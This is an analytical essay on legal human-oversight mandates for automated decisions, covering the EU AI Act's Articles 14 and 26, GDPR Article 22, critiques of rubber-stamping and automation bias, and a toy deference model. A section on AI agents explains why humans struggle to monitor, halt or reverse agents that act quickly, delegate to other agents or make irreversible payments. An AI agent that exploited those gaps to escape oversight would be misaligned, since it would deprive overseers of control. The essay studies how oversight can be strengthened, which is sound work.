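# Legal human-oversight requirements and overseers who lack the information to judge

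## What human-oversight laws require

A human-oversight requirement, or oversight mandate, is a legal rule that a person must be able to check, override or stop an automated system, or must take part in its decisions. Legislators apply such rules to systems that help decide who receives a benefit, job, loan or visa, and they rely on the person to catch the system's errors. The best-known example is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. EU data-protection law contains an older rule with a similar purpose.

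Suppose a benefits office's software compares claimants' tax and bank records, marks one claim as probable fraud, and recommends stopping the payments. The office may not leave that decision to software, so an official has to approve or reject the recommendation first. The screen shows a score and a few reasons for it. The official has forty more files to review that day, has never spoken to the claimant, and has no figures on how often the score is wrong for people with irregular earnings. Critics of oversight mandates, including the policy scholar Ben Green, who surveyed 41 such policies, argue that such an official is given responsibility for the decision without the knowledge or time to make it. They argue that the official's presence can even do harm, because it lets everyone else treat the system as safe.

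The official in this example is the overseer, the person an organisation assigns to watch or review a system's outputs while it is in use. The provider is the company that developed the system and placed it on the market. The benefits office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The AI Act's full definition of a deployer, quoted by the engineering association VDE, excludes only personal, non-professional use. Pressing "reject" is an override, a decision by the overseer that departs from the system's output or stops it.

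Two further terms describe ways oversight can fail. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without exercising judgment that could have changed the result. A long run of approvals does not prove rubber-stamping, since a careful overseer of an accurate system would also approve nearly everything. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output with too little scrutiny, even when other available evidence contradicts it. But an official who has no other evidence and follows the output may be making the best guess possible, and training on bias would not improve that guess.

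### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU product law already requires outside certification (Annex I of the Act, which includes medical devices, toys and lifts). It can also qualify if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, from biometrics and policing to education and employment. The fraud system belongs to the second group. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits under point 5(a) of that annex.

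The first paragraph of the article, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An audit a year later would not satisfy this requirement. But the duty is only to make oversight possible, so a provider can meet it in full even if nobody at the organization that buys the system monitors it.

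Oversight under paragraph 2 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Under the same paragraph, it matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. The overseer is therefore something of a last resort. The provider has already tested the system and dealt with the errors it could find, so the overseer is left with the rest, which may well be the hardest to see.

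Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others in advance for the deployer to carry out. The provider therefore chooses all the measures, although the deployer usually knows far more about the caseload, the staff and the people affected.

The fourth paragraph contains the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that it enables the overseers to do five things:

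- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, which the legislators mention by name, above all where the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
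- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Items (d) and (e) are powers that a software team can supply with fairly little work. The "reject" button in the benefits office covers most of (d). Items (a) to (c) concern knowledge about the system. An official who had mastered all three would know that the score performs badly for seasonal workers and would interpret it accordingly, but might still have no idea whether a particular claimant is a seasonal worker. The list does not mention independent information, meaning evidence about a case that the overseer has and the system does not. A court could perhaps read that requirement into the word "effectively" in the first paragraph, on the ground that nobody can effectively oversee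 a judgment without some separate basis for judging.

Item (b) requires only that the overseer be able to remain aware of a tendency, which is weaker than requiring them to resist it. A warning in the manual and a line on the screen might be enough to comply. Experiments can test whether such warnings change anyone's behaviour.

All five items are qualified by the words "as appropriate and proportionate". Some qualifier was probably unavoidable, because the same paragraph has to cover exam-marking software, credit scores and the control of a water supply, and a stop button that suits a pumping station is of little use to a clerk reviewing a single file. As a result, the article gives no quantities, such as a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, and it does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch the errors they are there to catch. A provider can cite the text to argue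 that two lines of explanation are proportionate, and a critic can cite it to argue that they are useless.

The legislators meant technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. A provider who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally published for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026. By that update, they had produced one such standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development. The Commission has also promised guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, but still refers to them as future work in its draft on classification.

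Paragraph 5 is much more specific and applies only to remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of the article requires a human to check every output. The paragraph does not require either person to look at anything beyond the two photographs being compared, so the second person may add a second judgment without any new evidence. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do a person the most harm, if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

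### What the deployer must do

The provider can only make oversight possible. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system runs. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or assists in a decision about them.

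Article 26(2) does not mention time separately, so time would have to count as "support", one of the four things the article lists. Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the measures the provider has indicated. Together, these provisions require the benefits office to choose a trained official with real power to say no, but largely let the office decide whether that official sees ten files a day or two hundred. One can argue that two hundred would breach the duty of support, but the Act contains no figure to back this up.

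Early practice suggests that compliance could be superficial. Organisations preparing for Article 26(2) tend to assume that an organisational chart is enough, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. A chart can show that someone has authority, but it is poor evidence of competence and doesn't show what information that person receives. Logs might be better evidence if the system records how long each case stayed open and how often the overseer departed from the output, but Article 26 requires organisations to keep only the logs the system generates.

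In 2026, the lawmakers relaxed a related requirement. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Commission proposed dropping this duty for organisations, but the Parliament and Council instead changed it to a duty to take measures that support literacy. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the new duty as an obligation of means, which does not require organisations to guarantee a particular level of literacy. Deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure that the systems' overseers have the necessary competence (Mondaq, 2026).

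### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The older European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as contractual necessity or explicit consent.

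The ban covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means. It no longer applies if a human takes part, so an organisation that wants to automate has an incentive to add a human as cheaply as it can. European data-protection regulators recognised this early. Under their joint guidelines, in the February 2018 version, organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Someone who routinely applies automatic profiles without actually influencing the result does not count. Oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and must come from a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

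That last condition goes further than anything in Article 14, because it concerns the individual case as well as the system. The guidelines give the example of a process that generates a recommendation about someone. If a human reviews the recommendation and takes account of other factors in making the final decision, the decision is not solely automated. These "other factors" are roughly equivalent to independent information. An official who sees only the score and the reasons behind it would struggle to meet this test, however conscientious.

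*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), quotes the 2018 guidelines and then turns the test into something close to a checklist for organisations. First, the reviewer must have the power to alter the outcome. A prison officer who handles a parole file containing an algorithmic prediction of reoffending cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement adds nothing. The reviewer must also be qualified to judge the matter, as a specialist in the relevant field of medicine would be for an automated diagnosis. Finally, the reviewer must be free to disagree. The AEPD warns that even without a formal rule, this freedom can be taken away by the money already spent on the system, a cap on the number of decisions staff may dispute, unpleasant consequences for those who dispute them, and a habit of deferring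 to the machine.

The remaining items are practical. The procedure has to let the person step in before the decision takes effect, which may be impossible when the decision is whether someone boards a flight. The person needs suitable tools, as well as information about the individual, how the organisation collected the input data, the system's limits, and the context the system left out. The person also needs enough time. The authority gives the hypothetical example of a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. Even a perfectly qualified reviewer with full authority could not do this, because it would mean reading about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour shift.

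This is a good list that covers most of what critics say about oversight in general. It has modest legal force because it is one national authority's reading of non-binding guidelines on a single article. It also gives no threshold between the absurd caseload and an acceptable one. Article 22 itself now reaches further, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a score can already be an automated decision if another organisation relies on it decisively.

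### Rules outside the EU

Other jurisdictions have mostly built on one of these two designs. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, is closer to the AI Act because it requires more human oversight when the stakes are higher. It sorts government systems into four impact levels. The original version let officials fully automate decisions at the lower two levels but required a human to make the final decision at the upper two.

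The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and then loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, a test regulators already used. The Act limits the general restriction to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Other significant automated decisions are lawful with safeguards, including the right of the person affected to ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

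In 2025, California's privacy agency completed rules for businesses whose technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The adopted text requires compliance by 1 January 2027. The rules define human involvement in unusually concrete terms. The person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the result. As under the GDPR, though, a business can avoid the rules by providing this kind of human involvement.

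### Adding a human does not change the classification

On the European Commission's reading, a provider cannot avoid the AI Act's high-risk classification by involving a human. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the only test for the Annex III list is whether the system's intended purpose includes one of the listed uses, and the Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change that purpose. The provider's duty to ensure human oversight applies once the system is high-risk.

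Under the Act's one exemption, Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, or improves work that a human has already completed. The amount of work people do around the system can help show that its task is that limited. The draft adds that a provider cannot get the exemption just by requiring human involvement. The exemption is never open to a system that profiles people, and a tool that scores individual claimants for fraud would very probably count as profiling.

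A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. Under the draft, the Commission would assess linked components as a whole where their joint output materially influences an individual decision. A preparatory component would lose its exemption if it fed such outputs into an individual case, and the draft gives the example of an application for essential public benefits. So the maker of the fraud system could not describe it as mere preparation if the official relies on it to reach a judgment.

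These guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance firm Secure Privacy nevertheless expects market regulators to start from the Commission's interpretation. The extended consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Legal 500 reported that the Commission had not yet adopted it as of 20 November.

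### When the duties begin

Almost none of the AI Act's oversight rules apply yet. The duties for high-risk AI, including those in Articles 14 and 26, were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

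| Systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses (benefits, hiring, credit, policing and others) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products (medical devices, toys, lifts and others) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators cited the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as their reasons, but they chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards on oversight are ready. A high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office that installs its fraud system in 2027 and doesn't change the design could therefore run it for about three years before Article 14 applied to it.

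Records of systems in use up to the end of 2026 cannot show whether Article 14 works, because the overseers were working under other rules or none. For most decisions about people in the EU, the oversight rule in force is still Article 22 of the GDPR, which is also being revised. The Commission has proposed to move away from the article's general ban and make automated decisions easier. An early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to remove the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22, according to the digital-rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks will start once the Parliament has settled its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

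## The legal argument that overseers get responsibility without knowledge

The AI Act's main oversight duties will not apply before December 2027, so critics have had to work mostly from the legal texts, comparing what they require of overseers with what psychologists know about people who supervise machines. The broadest such study, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), predates the Act. It examined 41 policy documents, of which 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned American risk-assessment tools that had already caused controversy, namely those that courts use to predict reoffending and one that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child neglect.

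Green searched for recent legislation, academic articles, news stories and vendors' manuals, then identified the principle each document stressed most. Green found three approaches. Twenty documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa also ban such decisions by default, whereas Brazil, Bahrain and Uganda allow them but protect the people affected. Twelve of these laws let a person ask for a human to look at the decision afterwards.

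Fourteen documents stress human discretion, meaning that an official is free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The remaining seven, including a Washington State law on facial recognition and the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human input. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green identifies three elements in them: the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output.

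These counts are weak evidence of what legislators prefer. All ten documents on the American risk tools fall under discretion, and they come largely from the vendors, agencies and courts that defended the tools. Only one of the fourteen is a law. Green also read an early version of the AI Act. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), the requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority appeared only in a non-binding recital in the Commission's proposal. Article 26(2) now makes it a binding duty.

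### The two flaws Green alleges

Green first claims that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions miss most of the disputed systems, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision. On a literal reading, any nominal human involvement also satisfies these restrictions. A right to human review afterwards helps only those who know about it and have the means to use it, and by then the decision may already have harmed them.

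Green argues against the discretion and "meaningful" approaches by citing experiments in which people often followed bad recommendations and overrode good ones. In Green's reading of the research, neither explanations nor training reliably fixed this problem. The first claim rests entirely on those experiments, so if their results do not apply to experienced officials, only a complaint about loose drafting remains.

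Green also argues, without relying on any particular experiment, that governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials do, and then ask the same officials to check the predictions, which is harder than making them. This is persuasive if the official and the algorithm use the same information, but much weaker if they don't. For example, an official may predict fraud worse than the software on average and still know, from a phone call, that an employer reported a claimant's wages twice.

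Green does consider algorithms that leave out an essential factor. People tend to give extra weight to whatever the algorithm measures, so Green says the agency should add the missing factor or stop using the tool. But staff learn some facts only by talking to the claimant, and no developer can add those in advance. Green also cites an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. That result fits badly with Green's general conclusion about human oversight and deserves more attention than the article gives it.

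The second alleged flaw follows from the first, because if overseers can't catch errors, a mandate mainly makes a faulty system look acceptable. Green's chief example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that changes none is useless. This is a good objection to the court's reasoning but a weaker one to oversight in general. A judge could follow the score in most cases and depart from it when the file contains something the tool didn't measure, so both the judge and the score would affect sentencing.

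Green also argues that mandates shift blame from the managers and vendors who chose a system to the person overseeing it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, the vendors blamed the investigators. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, later blamed them too. Green is surely right that the people who bought such a system bear much of the responsibility. But the case is an imperfect example of responsibility without knowledge, because the detectives could have looked for other evidence before making the arrest.

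According to Green, mandates would diminish leaders' accountability even if oversight worked. That seems too strong. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer and a deployer can both be responsible for the same risk, and the AI Act gives providers and deployers duties of their own.

### Four complaints that critics run together

Critics who say the overseer lacks knowledge can mean several things, and they seldom distinguish between them. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, lists twelve flawed assumptions about oversight.

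Two of the assumptions are about technology: that systems will stay within the conditions they were designed for, and that they will hand over to a human when a case is unusual. Seven are about people and machines working together: that automation leaves human judgment unaffected, that a supervised decision is not an automated one, that operators have the authority to decide, that a human and a machine do better together, that operators have a workable way to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The last three are about the operators themselves: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and intend to do it properly.

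The EDPS backs each item with an example or a study, which shows that the assumption can fail but not how often. Some examples fit loosely. For operators without authority, it cites the algorithm that set English exam grades in 2020, but the people who lacked authority in that case were outside advisers, who did not review individual grades. The briefing also disclaims any legal interpretation. Still, the assumption about handovers is important because software that cannot recognise an unusual case will not refer it to anyone, so the overseer may first hear of the problem from the person it harmed.

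At least four complaints recur in this list and Green's article, and the benefits official with forty files to review could make all of them.

The official may have no access to evidence. The score and the reasons for it come from records the software already holds, so if a record is wrong, nothing on the screen will reveal it. Training on automation bias cannot supply the missing evidence, and none of the five items in Article 14(4) covers it. Melanie Fink's 2026 chapter on the article, which Universiteit Leiden (2026) summarises, groups the Act's requirements under the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and their working environment, with no separate heading for evidence about the individual case. But *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with a question about what information the overseer receives in each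 individual case. It places the question under Article 14's first paragraph, which requires oversight to be effective. So at least some specialists already think this general standard covers evidence about the individual case.

A lack of understanding is a different problem. The official may have plenty of evidence about a claimant's seasonal work but not know that the score is unreliable for seasonal workers. Items (a) and (c) of Article 14(4) address this, and documentation and training can help. But the provider writes the documentation, and Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that the provider often lacks information about where and on whom the deployer will use the system. They add that the Act does not require the two to cooperate on oversight before first use. Providers must monitor their systems after sale, but by then the official may have been approving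 files for months.

Time matters because the official can use it to obtain evidence, for example by telephone. An official who has an hour but nothing except the same screen can only look at the score for longer. The law does not require that overseers get sufficient time. Corrêa and colleagues accept that one law for every sector could not set a number of minutes, but they argue that it could have required sufficient time for the system in question.

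Authority is the best protected of the four on paper, since Article 14(4) gives overseers the power to override and Article 26(2) requires deployers to appoint people with authority. In practice, managers can take it back. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides that the rules allowed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes permission to intervene from willingness to do so, and both from whether an intervention is feasible given its effort, delay and cost. For example, an official with full permission may still have to spend an afternoon on paperwork for each rejection.

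Corrêa and colleagues make a related distinction between overseers who are ineffective because they lack time, training or authority and overseers who have all three but still fail to detect errors. The article attributes the second group's failures mainly to psychological causes: too much trust in the machine, too little trust, and skills that decay with disuse. But a lack of evidence would produce the same failures in people with no bias. Which cause is more common matters for policy, because training overseers about bias doesn't give them the evidence they lack.

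### Which conditions for effective oversight Article 14 secures

Sterz and colleagues, a team from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Nearest text in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it | Art. 14(4)(d) and (e); "authority" in Art. 26(2) |
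| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it | Art. 14(4)(a) and (c), partly (b); "competence" and "training" in Art. 26(2) |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can remove | Art. 14(4)(d) and (e), partly (b) |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, with proper regard for the people affected | Little direct equivalent |

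All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues think the Act's list reflects the first three, but they call it a loose collection of items and worry that it is too vague to settle real cases.

Even this seems generous about epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues define it as requiring sufficient knowledge of the "decision situation", including which risks exist and what each possible intervention would lead to. In the benefits office, that means knowing whether stopping this claimant's payments would be a mistake. Items (a) and (c) give the official knowledge of the software, which is only part of what the definition requires. Sterz and colleagues notice part of this gap when they observe that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but never its input. An official might spot the wages entered twice by looking at the input,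 but could not do so from the output alone, however well it was explained.

The Act understandably leaves out fitting intentions because it regulates conduct, not motives. Sterz and colleagues suggest that its fines push people towards compliance. But an organisation can avoid a fine and still reward its staff for closing files quickly. Even a careful organisation may discourage overrides if it requires a written justification for each one, because overseers who can't think of a good explanation may let a doubtful output stand.

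According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for something. An overseer who could not have known that an output was wrong is therefore not morally responsible for letting it through, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. "Responsibility without knowledge" must then mean blame or legal liability, and Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a legal one. Overseers seem to feel the difference between moral responsibility and blame. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash. The law may still hold overseers liable for what they could not have known. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports Fink's warning that the overseer could become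 a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent.

### Why automation bias is hard to regulate

Article 14(4)(b) is the only provision of the Act that refers openly to the fallibility of overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find the decision to name one hard to explain. The reference to automation bias appeared in the Commission's draft of April 2021. A European Parliament opinion mentioned experiments on people who trust AI more than their own judgment, but the Act's final recitals contain no such explanation.

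Naming only automation bias could distort behaviour, because people also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when it is more accurate. A provider worried about automation bias alone has an incentive to fill the screen with doubts about the output, so that overseers err on the side of rejecting it. Wrong overrides then harm the deployer and applicants whose correct approvals an overseer reverses. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that naming only automation bias can be read as a deliberate choice to tolerate human error as long as power doesn't shift to the machine. That reading is charitable, and the legislative history does little to support it.

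The duty also falls on only one of the responsible parties. Article 14 binds the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But research also links automation bias to tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which are up to the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's duty in Article 26(2) to ensure competence, training and support should include awareness of automation bias. This reading is plausible, but no court has tested it yet. Without it, a provider could show a careful warning to an overseer whose employer allows thirty seconds per file, and both provider and employer could claim to have met their obligations.

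The awareness duty also raises a problem of proof. Because awareness is a state of mind, providers will be tempted to treat giving notice as enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nothing does not make it so. But under that test, someone has to show that the bias occurred. One bad decision will rarely prove it, since a bias is a pattern, and re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts would have to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and check records such as the time stamps on decisions.

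Even an expert needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target, although one more woman would have produced exact parity. An overseer who accepts the list may be deferring to the tool, or may have reasonably judged that the numbers are too small to prove anything. EU discrimination law would also not decide the matter by the provider's 80% threshold.

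### An overseer is more than someone who clicks "approve"

Defenders of Article 14 can fairly say that much of the criticism targets weaker rules, such as limits on "solely" automated decisions. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and a person who only adds a signature does not meet that standard.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes humans "in the loop" from humans "on the loop". A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process would run without them but they can stop or change it. The paper defines an overseer as someone on the loop who is also systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Someone who must click "approve" on every case is therefore in the loop, but clicking does not make them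 an overseer.

This helps counter the idea that more human involvement always means more oversight, but it doesn't fit the Act neatly. Article 14(4)(b) applies particularly to systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, and paragraph 5 plainly requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's terms, and they accept that one person can hold both roles. They consider combining the roles risky, because a person who helps run a process has less distance from it.

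They propose adding people at other levels, such as someone who reviews patterns across many decisions. In the benefits office, that person might notice that the software flags seasonal workers three times as often as anyone else, which no official could learn from a single file. That pattern still wouldn't show which flagged claimants were honest.

European data-protection law may be moving in a similar direction. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on decisive reliance on a score in a case concerning the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Laux and Ruschemeier infer from the ruling that an organisation could train its overseers, warn them about bias and comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

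### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

There could be reasons to have an overseer even if the overseer catches few errors. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) mentions human dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and Corrêa and colleagues add empathy. Article 14(2) refers to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and doesn't list any of these reasons as an aim, although dignity is a fundamental right in the EU.

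Accountability is the most common of these reasons and probably the weakest. Software cannot compensate a victim or be deterred by a penalty, so the law needs a person or organisation that can, but that doesn't mean it should be the overseer. If Sterz and colleagues are right about what responsibility requires, naming an uninformed overseer provides someone to blame without making anyone properly answerable. The deployer would be a better candidate because it set the caseload and chose the software.

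The case for empathy is largely about information. Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher whose student keeps failing tests. The teacher talks to the student, learns that the student has a learning disability or has to care for siblings at home, and offers extra time. The teacher's sympathy matters, but so does the conversation, because it gave the teacher a fact that no grading software had. An overseer who never meets the people in the files has little chance to show this kind of empathy.

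Contestability, the ability of the person affected to challenge a decision, works better. A claimant who appeals can bring payslips or explain a gap in the records, which gives the human hearing the appeal evidence that the system lacked. Green's objection still applies, because many people will never appeal and others will win only after months without money. Appeals are therefore not enough on their own, but the human reviewer can still be useful in the cases that are appealed.

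Dignity is harder to assess. Some people want a human to consider their case even if the outcome would be the same, and accuracy figures can't show that they are wrong to want this. But an official who approves a file without reading it has not considered the case. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* also notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system when they know a human is involved. If the human rarely catches errors, that trust is misplaced and is an example of the false security Green describes.

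### Whether Article 14 can work for AI agents

In the cases so far, the overseer accepts or rejects a single output. AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions with little supervision, often don't present one. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine for a month. Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. Someone checking each sale separately might have seen no reason to stop any of them.

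Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over AI agents. It assumes that an overseer can follow the system's behaviour as it happens, but agents may act faster than people can read and may delegate work to other agents. It also assumes that someone can halt the system safely. An automatic emergency stop needs a predefined trigger, but an agent in a new situation may fail in a way nobody anticipated. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may no longer be possible if, for example, the agent has already sent a payment.

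The information problem also extends to the developer of the underlying model. A provider that builds an agent on another firm's general-purpose model must explain the agent's limits to the deployer, but the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough detail for the provider to do so. The overseer therefore depends on a provider that may not understand the model much better than the overseer does.

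Gardhouse and colleagues go further and argue that deployers do not have to implement the oversight measures that providers specify. Corrêa and colleagues read the same articles as requiring deployers to implement them. The second reading seems stronger for simple measures, because the Act requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, but it is unclear whether that general duty extends to an elaborate monitoring arrangement. The question will not arise for many agents, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems.

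One reply is to move the human's work earlier. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that reacting to an agent's behaviour has structural limits, and proposes that people set boundaries before the agent acts. An office could let an agent request documents from claimants but never let it stop a payment. Baum and Laux describe the same idea and add that the human must be able to inspect the results and revise the boundaries, since otherwise setting them would just be ordinary design. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests also keeping some oversight during operation, with a person confirming high-impact actions while the agent continues any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

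Both proposals are sensible and reduce the number of decisions a person has to make. Boundaries alone probably would not satisfy Article 14, because its first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. Confirmation prompts fit that wording better, but they again rely on the official with the "approve" button, who now has to understand a whole chain of earlier actions to judge the next one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also leaves open who should set the boundaries, and the Act's division of duties between provider and deployer does not clearly settle the question.

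### What a reading of the law cannot settle

Legal analysis can establish that Article 14 demands effectiveness and has no rule on time or case evidence, but these findings don't establish how many errors overseers catch, or how many more they would catch with half the caseload. Sterz and colleagues say that parts of their scheme, such as which working conditions support which of the four requirements, need considerable empirical research. Regulators face the same problem. Compliance tests could range from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works in a given application, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). A checklist can confirm that an overseer has a manual and an override button, but only a trial can show whether the overseer uses either of them well.

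The texts also contain no explanation of why overseers fail. If the log shows that the benefits official approves 98 of every 100 recommendations, the software might be very accurate, or the official might have no evidence except the score, no time to look at anything else, a manager who dislikes rejections, or a habit of trusting computers. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to change what the official knows about the claimants while keeping the caseload, the training and the manager the same.

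## Models of deference when human and machine know different things

In a model, a researcher can change what the official knows while keeping everything else the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fraud software recommends stopping payments in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Acting on a correct recommendation gains 1 unit, acting on a wrong one loses 5 because it leaves an honest claimant without money, and rejecting a recommendation scores 0.

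An official who sees only the recommendations can't tell the 100 from the 900, so he or she has to treat them all alike. Rejecting everything scores 0, and approving everything scores 900 − 500 = 400. The official should therefore rubber-stamp every case, even without any automation bias.

Now suppose the official opens each file and runs a check that flags 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. The official overturns the flagged cases, which are 60 wrong recommendations and 45 right ones. The office then acts on 855 right recommendations and 40 wrong ones, for a total of 855 − 200 = 655. The check adds 255 units over 1,000 cases, so review is worthwhile as long as it uses less than 0.255 units per case.

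In this example, 43% of the official's overrides are mistakes. A manager who counted only the mistakes might tell the official to stop overriding the machine, and the office would lose the 255 units.

Real evidence can also be useless if it is too weak to change the decision. At these stakes, the official should approve a recommendation unless the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in six. A weaker check might flag 20% of the wrong recommendations and 15% of the right ones. A flag would then raise the chance of error from 10% to about 13%, which is still below one in six, so the official should approve the recommendation anyway.

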